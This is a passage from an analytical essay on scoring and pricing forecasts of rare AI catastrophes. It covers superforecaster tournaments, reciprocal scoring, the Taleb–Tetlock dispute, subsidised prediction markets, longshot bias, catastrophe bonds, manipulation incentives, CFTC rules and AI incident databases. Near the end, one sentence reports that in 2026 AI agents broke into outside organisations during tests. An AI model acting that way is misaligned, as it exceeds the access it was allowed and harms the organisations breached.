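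The median panellist in both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. If superforecasters still believed, as in 2022, that AGI by 2070 would mean a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, they should now put the overall chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.6% or more. This figure is rough because the two surveys define AGI differently and probably involve different people, but it suggests that the tournament's 0.38% is out of date.

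### Low forecasts on forecasting platforms

Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that discovered the superforecasters. It competed in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that its average Brier scores over four years and more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts.

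The tournament record contains almost nothing about events that were unlikely from the start. The organisers chose events that their question writers judged between 10% and 90% likely, and avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. Forecasters could still give probabilities below 5% as a deadline approached, but doing that well means noticing that time is running out, a different skill from judging how often a rare kind of event occurs. Tetlock and colleagues report no separate calibration for very low forecasts.

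Checking whether forecasts of rare events are too low would take a large set of questions. Suppose forecasters give 300 independent events a 1% chance each. If they are right, about three will happen, and if the true chance is 3%, about nine will. A funder who called the forecasts too low after seeing seven or more events would wrongly reject accurate forecasts about 3% of the time and catch the threefold error about 80% of the time.

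Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, which caps the worst possible score at 6.9 (using natural logarithms) instead of infinity. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and the chance of extinction at 0.0001%. Anyone with those beliefs would have to enter 0.1% for both on Metaculus, overstating the first risk tenfold and the second a thousandfold. A crowd forecast near 0.1% may therefore mean only that many people wanted to enter a lower number.

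Questions about quantities have a similar limit. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a small amount of probability to every forecast, equivalent to spreading 1% evenly across the question's range. Each tenth of the range therefore gets at least about 0.1%, even if the forecaster thinks it nearly impossible. The site also scores an outcome beyond the end of the range as a yes/no question. If a question about losses stops at $10 billion and the actual loss is larger, two forecasters who gave the same probability to passing $10 billion get the same score, even if one expected a possible $20 billion loss and the other feared $2 trillion. The rule is still proper, but a funder learns nothing from it about severity beyond the end of the range.

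Platforms that rank people by how much they beat the crowd on average discourage good forecasters from working on unlikely events. Sempere and Lawsen imagine an event that the crowd puts at 5% but one good forecaster knows won't happen. If she enters 0%, she beats the crowd's Brier score by a few thousandths at most. Good forecasters typically beat it by 0.05 or more per question, so answering would lower her average and she does better to skip the question. Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes this problem, but people can then gain by copying the crowd on every question, which makes the crowd forecast slower to respond to news.

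No tournament of human judgement appears to have used a tail-weighted rule. The closest example is the contest on Red Sea temperatures, but its forecasts came from statisticians' models. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring tiny probabilities with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. It also proposes breaking an unlikely event into a chain of conditional questions so that forecasters rarely have to give a very small number.

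Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rejected the idea of penalising underestimates of a catastrophe more heavily than overestimates. They argued that forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers should then decide how cautious to be. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, they thought researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. This is a good argument against improper rules, but it doesn't apply to proper tail weights, which change the reward for accuracy while still making it best for forecasters to report what they believe. The three describe proper rules as treating overestimates and underestimates symmetrically, but the logarithmic score they recommend already penalises underestimates of a small risk more heavily.

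### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is a form of intersubjective scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's judgements. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favour, the organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. If forecasters expect the other team to think hard and answer honestly, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

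But outcomes other than honest effort can also be stable. If both teams expect everyone to say 1%, everyone does best by saying 1%, whatever the evidence. Teams could also agree on an answer in advance, or settle for the first guess that a lazy forecaster would make. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hope to prevent this by setting rules that make collusion impractical and choosing people who care about the truth. They also want organisers to treat these scores with caution until they have been validated against real outcomes.

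Tests so far, such as the experiment in which reciprocal scoring matched an ordinary proper scoring rule, cover questions that resolved soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that forecasters' scores for predicting other people's forecasts correlate highly with their scores for predicting events, at least in the short run. Nobody knows whether the correlation holds for events decades away or for probabilities below 1%.

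In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers (the top fifth by reciprocal score) gave lower estimates of risk than everyone else, according to Hadshar.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
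| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another, as the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity. The scores may therefore be a poor reason to give the low figures more weight, even if skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting events.

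The same results could arise without any skill. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do. A forecaster who assumes this will get a good reciprocal score if her own view is typical and a poor one if it is unusual, whether or not the unusual view is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which fits this explanation. The method may therefore reward conformity. If one expert learns something alarming about an AI system that nobody else knows, an ordinary score would eventually reward her for using it in her forecast. The reciprocal score rewards her only for predicting the forecasts of people who don't know it.

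Reciprocal scoring lets the funder put a heavy weight on small probabilities without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the other team's median will be 3%, and it turns out to be 0.38%. The error is only 2.6 percentage points, but it is 0.9 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the forecaster's best answer is her median guess on either scale, so the funder is free to use the logarithmic one, which penalises errors on tiny probabilities more heavily. This would encourage more careful predictions of what forecasters think about the tail, but it would improve forecasts of the tail itself only if the forecasters know something about it.

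### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argues that yes/no tournaments give no information about catastrophic losses. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project, disagrees. They tried to settle the matter together, and in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) they distinguished yes/no bets from real exposures, where losses vary with the size of the event, and warned that yes/no bets capture such exposures poorly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say the collaboration later broke down partly because Tetlock did not accept that institutions could be made robust to every shock without first estimating which shocks were likely.

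In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall, because a fall, though unlikely, could be enormous. He compares a yes/no forecast of "collapse" to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

The mathematics is simple. Let P_x be the chance that a loss exceeds x. The average cost of losses above a threshold K, counting all other outcomes as zero, is

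$$K P_K+\int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

A yes/no question about the threshold gives only P_K, and so only the term on the left. Suppose two forecasters agree that a loss above $1 billion has a 1% chance, which makes that term $10 million. Suppose also that the tail follows a power law, in which P_x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Taleb's α is one divided by the tail index used earlier, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The integral adds $5 million if the first forecaster thinks α is 3, and $100 million if the second thinks it is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite.

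Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that pandemics have a tail exponent α below 1, and call using tournaments to judge such risks a "masquerade". They say that with α at about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. They would use extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations, because tail shape is more stable than averages and can be extrapolated.

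Tetlock and colleagues reply that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts answer short-run questions, some of which might give early warning of something worse, and never aimed to measure tails. They also argue that people who prefer caution still need probabilities. Anyone can invent a frightening story about a new technology, and Taleb himself accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous. Deciding which stories to ignore requires judging how unlikely they are, and accuracy helps. They ask what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if advisers with a proven record had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

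Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether selecting and training superforecasters improves judgement about tail risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. In the approximate curves they use to illustrate the effect of skill, superforecasters who warn of 84% of events also give false alarms for 50% of non-events, while ordinary forecasters need a false-alarm rate of 67% to catch as many events. If the same rates applied to a one-in-a-thousand event, superforecasters would give about 600 false alarms for each disaster they foresaw, and ordinary forecasters about 800. For tail risks, Tetlock and colleagues would switch to severity forecasts and a scoring rule such as the logarithmic score.

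In their answer, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) add that a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in the size of the loss. Suppose a planner wants the loss that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded but uses one that actually has a 1% chance. The planner's figure is too low by a factor of about two if α is 3, and by a factor of 100 if α is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues also doubt that officials could use better probabilities. They suggest that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% might make no practical difference.

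Taleb is right that one yes/no question can't measure an open-ended loss, but questions about many thresholds can. The integral in the formula adds up the yes/no probabilities at each threshold, and a threshold-weighted score rewards forecasters for getting those probabilities right. Taleb objects that copying an open-ended loss would take infinitely many bets. Real losses have a ceiling, but it may be very high. In the example with α at 1.1, thresholds up to $1 trillion account for only half of the $100 million. The other half depends on losses with a chance of less than 1 in 200,000, which no tournament could check. Taleb's preferred method also has to extrapolate to losses that rare, and it starts from a record of past disasters, which AI doesn't have.

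His argument matters less for extinction, since whether fewer than 5,000 people survive is a yes/no question in substance as well as in form. It applies fully to the tournament's question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, where "yes" covers everything from 800 million deaths to the death of nearly everyone. In both cases, there are still too few events to test the forecasters.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues ask why superforecasters need public and charitable money if they are so accurate, and why they don't bet on sports and elections, where outcomes are yes/no and data are plentiful. Winning such bets would be good evidence of skill with probabilities of ordinary size. Tetlock's team already has such evidence, and Taleb accepts that yes/no events can be forecastable.

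## What prediction markets show about unlikely events

In a prediction market, a Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so a Yes price of 1 cent amounts to a forecast of about 1%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it and expect a profit, so forecasters could prove themselves with money, as Taleb and colleagues wanted. But a trader who lowers the Yes price of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe earns very little on a large stake, and a subsidy lets her earn more only by staking more.

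### How a subsidised market works

In an ordinary market a trader needs somebody to take the other side of her bet, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy for such thin markets in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* and worked out its costs in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with her own. When the question resolves, she receives the score of her forecast and pays the score of the forecast she replaced. With the logarithmic score, a trader who moves the probability from p₀ to p₁ gains

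$$b\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad b\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

A subsidised market is run at a loss. The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter b, which sets how much money it takes to move the market price. The post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as what the sponsor pays for each unit of information, and notes that the information then becomes public, so other people benefit without paying.

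To a trader, the scheme looks like a machine that always quotes a price. Suppose it has sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts. It calculates the cost function, which Osterrieder, in *Day 9*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the logarithmic score:

$$C(y,n)=b\ln\left(e^{y/b}+e^{n/b}\right).$$

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of one more Yes contract is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so it rises as people buy Yes and falls as they buy No. When the Yes and No counts are equal, the price is 50 cents. To start the price at 1 cent with b at $100,000, the sponsor sets the No count about 459,500 above the Yes count.

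Each trader pays off the one before her, so the sponsor owes only b times the difference between the last score and the first, however many people trade. If b is $100,000 and the price starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most $69,315. If the price starts at 1 cent, the largest loss is $460,517, which the sponsor owes if the price has climbed to $1 and the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't happen, the sponsor loses at most $1,005. Hanson shows that a sponsor who believes the starting price can expect to lose at most b times its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, or $5,600 if that price is 1 cent. If traders instead cut the price from 1 cent to 0.1 cents and the catastrophe happens, they owe the sponsor $230,259.

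The logarithmic rule also suits catastrophes because a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged. Hanson proves this, and proves that no other rule does so when there are three or more possible outcomes. If AGI by 2035 has a 5% chance and a catastrophe has a 2% chance given AGI, the two together have a 0.1% chance, but traders never have to deal in prices below 2 cents. For a fixed b, the maximum expected cost of covering every combination of events is no higher than that of covering the events separately.

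A sponsor can also weight the tail by running several linked markets with different values of b. A market with a small b might cover whether losses will pass $1 billion, and one with a large b might cover how far beyond that they will go. The values of b then act like the weight function in a threshold-weighted score, provided the program keeps the linked prices consistent. If it doesn't, traders could make a riskless profit from the mismatch.

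### Correcting a price from 1% to 0.1%

Suppose b is $100,000, the Yes price is 1 cent and a trader believes the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. She buys No contracts until the Yes price falls to 0.1 cents, which takes 231,163 contracts at an average of 99.6 cents, or $230,259. If nothing happens, she receives $231,163, a gain of $905, or 0.39%. The same money earning 4% a year would make as much in about five weeks. If the catastrophe happens, she loses her whole stake.

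A larger subsidy doesn't change the return, because the gain and the capital both grow in proportion to b.

| Liquidity parameter b | Capital needed | Gain if nothing happens | A year's interest on the capital at 4% | Sponsor's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $23,026 | $90 | $921 | $46,052 |
| $100,000 | $230,259 | $905 | $9,210 | $460,517 |
| $1,000,000 | $2,302,585 | $9,050 | $92,103 | $4,605,170 |

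The subsidy can therefore cover the trader's research, which costs the same whatever her stake, but not the interest she loses by tying up her money. In a one-year market, that interest is about ten times what she gains from being right. Splitting the year into monthly markets doesn't help, because the chance of a catastrophe in one month is about a twelfth of the yearly chance. The return shrinks in proportion to the waiting time and still comes to about 0.39% a year.

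A trader who thinks the price is too low faces a much better bet. If the price is 0.1 cents and she believes the chance is 1%, she can raise the price to 1 cent, losing $905 if nothing happens and gaining $230,259 if the catastrophe does. By her own estimate, she expects to make about $1,400. A subsidised market should therefore correct an underestimate of a rare risk far more readily than an overestimate, as long as traders trust it to pay after a catastrophe.

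### Longshot bias on Kalshi and Polymarket

Real markets tend to overprice unlikely events, at least judging by buyers' losses. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) followed 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, a federally licensed exchange in the United States. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Across all contracts, traders who accepted a price somebody else had posted lost 31% on average, while those who posted the prices lost 10%.

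Interest can't explain this, because all the prices came from the ten days before a market closed, and 4% a year is about 0.1% over ten days. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias was about as strong in the busiest fifth of markets as in most of the others, though it seemed weaker in 2025 than in 2024. Fees add to buyers' losses. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan shows in theory that fees create a form of longshot bias even in a market that would otherwise price events correctly.

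Other Kalshi data show a milder bias. In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, jonbecker analysed 72.1 million trades and found that contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so their buyers lost about 16%. Buyers of Yes at 1 cent lost 41% on average, so those events happened about six times in a thousand. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Their losses compensate market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, for what they lose to better-informed traders. A market on catastrophes would nearly always settle No, so it would attract the same excess betting on Yes.

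Even the sign of the bias on Polymarket, the largest blockchain-based prediction market, depends on how researchers group the contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades up to March 2026 to calculate the return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways.

| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% interval |
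|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% |

An event such as a presidential election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate. Suppose one event has nine longshots that lose 20% on average and another has a single longshot that gains 30%. The average contract then loses 15%, but the average event gains 5%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that events with many contracts had lower returns on longshots, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the first and third rows. Traders also put disproportionately more money into events where longshots did badly, which accounts for the second row. A funder who set up a ladder of contracts at 20 loss thresholds would create one of these many-contract events.

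Buyers' losses are also a poor guide to how wrong the probabilities are. When every contract counted equally, longshots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, but buyers still lost money on average. This is because an error of a given size affects the return more when the price is lower, and the contracts that paid out less often than their prices implied tended to be cheaper. When contracts were weighted by the number purchased, longshots paid out 0.23 points less often than their prices implied. An error of a quarter of a point hardly matters at 5%, but it is more than twice the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event.

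The bias also varies by subject and by time to settlement. Longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency by either main measure, but made a profit in sports. In technology, the category closest to AI, they lost about 21% when each contract counted equally and 19% when each dollar did, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that contracts on unlikely daily temperatures were overpriced mainly when settlement was still some way off. In the final 1 to 12 hours, the likely outcomes were overpriced instead, by almost ten times as much. Applying the same longshot correction to every market price below 10 cents would therefore make some forecasts worse.

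### Price steps and spreads

During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi quoted prices only in whole cents from 1 to 99. A trader who believed a risk was 0.1% could not sell the contract below 1 cent. A price of 1 cent on such an exchange could therefore reflect a belief that the risk is about 1% or far lower, just as a forecast of 0.1% on Metaculus could reflect a belief of 0.1% or far lower.

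Trading costs make small probabilities even harder to infer from prices. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller offers. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured it in 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. The median spread, as a share of the price midway between the two offers, was 18.2% in the 33 markets priced below 10 cents, 13.4% in those between 10 and 20 cents, and 4% in those near 50 cents.

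In cents, the spread on unlikely events is no wider, since an 18% spread on a contract priced below 10 cents is less than two cents, and a 4% spread on a 50-cent contract is two cents. But a one-cent spread is enough to hide the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 1% risk. Dubach leans towards the explanation that percentage spreads are wide because market makers can gain only a little by selling an unlikely contract and can lose a lot. The data couldn't distinguish this from the effect of traders' fondness for longshots.

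### Interest on long-dated contracts

Most questions about AI catastrophes run for years, so lost interest costs traders much more than fees and spreads. A trader who believes the risk is 0.1% and can earn 4% elsewhere will buy No on a one-year contract only if the Yes price is above about 3.9 cents. On a ten-year contract with the same total risk, the Yes price has to be above about 32 cents. Buyers of Yes tie up far less money, so interest costs push the prices of unlikely events upwards.

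Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites Page and Clemen (2013), who examined 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade. They estimated that prices of contracts with more than 100 days to run were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, with unlikely events overpriced. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. When Maresca wrote, in February 2026, the rates were 3.25% and 4% respectively. Few long contracts had finished under the new terms, so Maresca tested the effect of interest in simulated markets.

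In each simulation, ten AI traders running on GPT-5.2 had $10,000 each. Every trader saw 200 random draws from the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, and then traded for ten rounds. They could also keep money in a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky one that averaged 10%. Maresca ran 400 simulations, varying whether the event resolved in four days or two years and whether open positions earned interest.

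| Time to settlement | Interest on positions | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| Two years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Two years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, compared with the roughly 6 points that theory had predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the added error. Maresca suggests that earlier studies overstated the problem, since distant events are also harder to forecast and real traders know less about them. However, the simulated traders all had good information, and traders in a real market on AI catastrophes would not.

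The result is encouraging for ordinary long-range questions but is weak evidence about a 0.1% risk. Even the best markets in the simulation missed the true probability by about two percentage points, 20 times the size of such a risk, and Maresca tested nothing rarer than 5%. Evidence from Polymarket also suggests that capital costs aren't the main cause of longshot bias. In some Polymarket events, traders can use the same collateral for several contracts because only one can win, so selling longshots takes less cash. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of longshots lost at least as much in those events as in others.

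An exchange can pay traders interest at no cost to the sponsor by investing their stakes in Treasury bills and passing on the income. A trader who corrects a price from 1% to 0.1% would then earn 0.39% a year above the safe rate, which may still be too little to justify the risk of losing the whole stake.

### Payment in a ruined world

Doubts about payment after a catastrophe distort market prices, just as they distort forecasters' reports. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% but thinks a dollar won afterwards would be worth only ten cents to her today. She will pay about 0.1 cents for a $1 Yes contract, and nothing if the event is human extinction.

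This lowers the price while lost interest raises it, but the two effects don't cancel out to give an accurate price. On a one-year contract that pays no interest, a trader who shares these beliefs and could earn 4% elsewhere sells Yes only above 3.9 cents. She would ask for almost the same price if she thought the risk was 0.1%, because nearly all of her asking price covers the lost interest. Between 0.1 and 3.9 cents neither side wants to trade, so the price in a subsidised market would stay wherever in that range the sponsor had set it. If the exchange pays full interest, the upward effect disappears, and buyers and sellers agree on a price of 0.1 cents, a tenth of the probability they all believe.

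One remedy is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI may kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the money before any extinction, and Caplan is owed money only if people are still around to pay it. Ignoring interest, the bet is fair if the chance of extinction by then is 50%. If money earns 2% a year above inflation, it is fair at about 35%.

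For small risks, the method measures the borrower's reliability more than the danger. Suppose the safe interest rate is 4% and two people make a one-year bet on a catastrophe after which money would still be useful. In return for $100 now, a pessimist who puts the risk at 1% could promise to pay up to $105.05 if the catastrophe doesn't happen. An optimist who puts it at 0.1% would need only $104.10. Their risk estimates differ tenfold, but the payments differ by only 95 cents, so a small doubt about whether the pessimist will repay would outweigh the disagreement. She could pledge her house as security and go on living in it, but pledging cash would defeat the purpose of being paid up front.

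An ordinary loan is already a bet on extinction, because the borrower gets money now and nobody will repay it if humanity dies out. A pessimist who can borrow at market rates can therefore spend now without a special contract. If enough people expected extinction, they would borrow more and interest rates would rise. But an extra 1% a year would be hard to distinguish from the effects of inflation, growth and government borrowing.

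### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers also put money behind estimates of unlikely disasters, on a much larger scale than prediction markets do. In a catastrophe bond, investors place money in a trust that holds safe assets such as Treasury bills. They receive the interest plus a yearly premium from the insurer that issued the bond. If a defined disaster happens, such as a hurricane of a certain strength, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. In prediction market terms, the investors hold "No" contracts that earn interest, and the insurer pays for "Yes". The trust removes two obstacles that traders face, because the money earns a return until the bond ends and the insurer doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise to pay.

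The premium typically overstates the chance of a very unlikely disaster, however. Investors ask for several times the expected loss because they could lose so much at once. Suppose a $100 million bond has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, so the expected loss is $1 million. If investors ask for $3 million, someone who took the premium for a forecast would conclude that the risk was 3%. The underlying estimate usually comes from a firm that uses a long record to simulate thousands of possible hurricanes or earthquakes. Investors adjust that estimate and add a charge for risk. AI has no comparable record, so a bond's price would depend mostly on the charge and on whichever model the issuer chose.

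In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds covering pandemics, a risk somewhat like an AI catastrophe. Investors in the riskier class of bonds lost all their money in 2020 because of COVID-19. The money reached poor countries only after the disease had spread around the world, because the terms required a minimum number of deaths in several countries and a waiting period. An AI bond would need similar terms, and it would also be hard to prove that AI had caused the losses.

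Existing insurance for AI mostly covers ordinary failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI products since 2018 against performing worse than their makers promise, and such failures are common enough to estimate from data. Bonds that cover cyberattacks insure against events closer to a catastrophe. The insurer Beazley issued the first in January 2023, for $45 million. An attack carried out by AI could trigger such a bond, but its price also reflects the risk of attacks by people, so we can't tell from it how much of the risk is due to AI.

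Insurance prices also carry no information about losses beyond the policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion has no reason to distinguish a $10 billion disaster from a $10 trillion one. If the disaster would bankrupt the insurer anyway, the insurer has no reason to charge for the worst outcomes.

### Manipulation and profiting from harm

People might trade to change the forecast rather than to make money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens is correctly priced at 0.1 cents, and the market maker's liquidity parameter b is $100,000. Somebody who wants stricter laws on AI could raise the price to 1 cent for $905, or to 10 cents for $10,436, and would lose only that amount if no catastrophe happened. Anyone who wanted to bring the price back from 1 cent to 0.1 cents would need to put up $230,259.

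An AI company that wanted to look safe could do even better by pushing the price down. If the right price were 1 cent, pushing it to 0.1 cents would make the company $905 in every year without a catastrophe. It would need $230,259 in cash, which it would lose only in a year with a catastrophe, when it might be bankrupt anyway. Traders could correct the price cheaply by buying Yes, provided they trusted the market to pay them after a catastrophe. Maresca cites Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who show that the effects of manipulation can last a long time and that thin markets are the easiest to manipulate. A larger b makes manipulation more expensive in both directions, and interest payments would too if they attracted more traders.

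A market in disasters also rewards people for causing them. Someone able to bring about the event could buy Yes shares until the price rose from 0.1 cents to 50 cents, risking about $69,000 to make a profit of about $621,000. Raising b to reward research raises this profit in the same proportion. In 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay if the club's shares fell.

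A saboteur who could cause a disaster on the scale of an AI catastrophe could make more money in the stock market than from any plausible subsidy, so a prediction market adds little incentive for sabotage. It adds more for small events, because an employee of an AI company might be able to cause, hide or not prevent an incident that would win them a few hundred thousand dollars. Sponsors can limit how much each person may bet, but that also limits how much any one trader can earn by correcting the price.

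### US rules on contracts about disasters

Public disgust can end a market before anyone measures its effects. In 2003 the US Defense Department's research agency cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market, on which Hanson had worked, a day after two senators attacked it as a place to bet on terrorism. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, now has a detailed procedure for such contracts. PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026) describes the first proposal, made in June. The commission approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, and Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) gives its title as "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations".

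According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), the CFTC's rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step test. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything unlawful under federal or state law (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). It then asks whether the contract is against the public interest, and it expects the answer to be yes for the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. If it issues no order within 90 days, the contract can stay on the market.

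AI catastrophes are not on the list, so how a contract is treated would depend on what caused the harm. A contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack would almost certainly fail review. A contract on losses from AI-enabled cybercrime would also face review because it involves unlawful activity, but it could pass, since the CFTC considers whether a contract is useful for hedging and price discovery, and insurers could use this one for both. A contract on an accident, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid by mistake, might fall outside the five listed activities.

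In a review, the CFTC also considers whether a contract can settle reliably, how easily traders could manipulate it and whether they could misuse confidential information. A contract on extinction could not settle reliably, because nobody would be left to settle it. Contracts on incidents inside AI companies are vulnerable to manipulation and misuse of confidential information, because the people with the best information could also cause or conceal the incident.

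The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register. The Defiant's *US Event-Contract Rules* (2026) reported in October that courts were divided over state gambling laws, so a state could still challenge an exchange for offering a contract that the CFTC allows.

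## Which AI outcomes could be scored this way

A scoring rule or market can reward accuracy only if somebody can observe the outcome and settle the question. The authorities count some of the money people lose to AI-assisted fraud every day. Precursors, the smaller events on the path to a catastrophe, made the news in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations during tests. A catastrophe itself would be observed at most once.

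### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI, has grown quickly. Globaia, a website that catalogues such cases, cites fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026) reports that by October 2025 the year's count had passed the total for 2024.

A funder shouldn't pay people to forecast these counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains how 148 new entries reached the database between May and July 2026. After reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, which produced a cluster of entries. Another entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. He warns that the clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. The total depends partly on where the editor looks, so someone forecasting it would do best to study the editor's plans.

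AI incident databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database had reached entry 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles, including a lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT. *RiskNet* (2026) contains 54,386 incidents, also drawn from the news. Its heavy tail is in press coverage rather than harm, since most incidents attract few reports and a handful attract a great many.

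Data on the severity of AI incidents is harder to find than data on their frequency. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the AI Incident Database's entries for severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5. The ratings put incidents in order of severity but don't measure how much worse a 5 is than a 4. According to MIT, a language model assigns the ratings, so a change of model could shift them.

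A scorer can still use ratings that only rank incidents. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier scores over five thresholds here, from "at least 1" to "at least 5". The funder chooses a weight for each threshold in place of the missing distances between ratings, and the rule stays proper. But ten top-rated incidents are very few to score, and the top rating has no upper limit.

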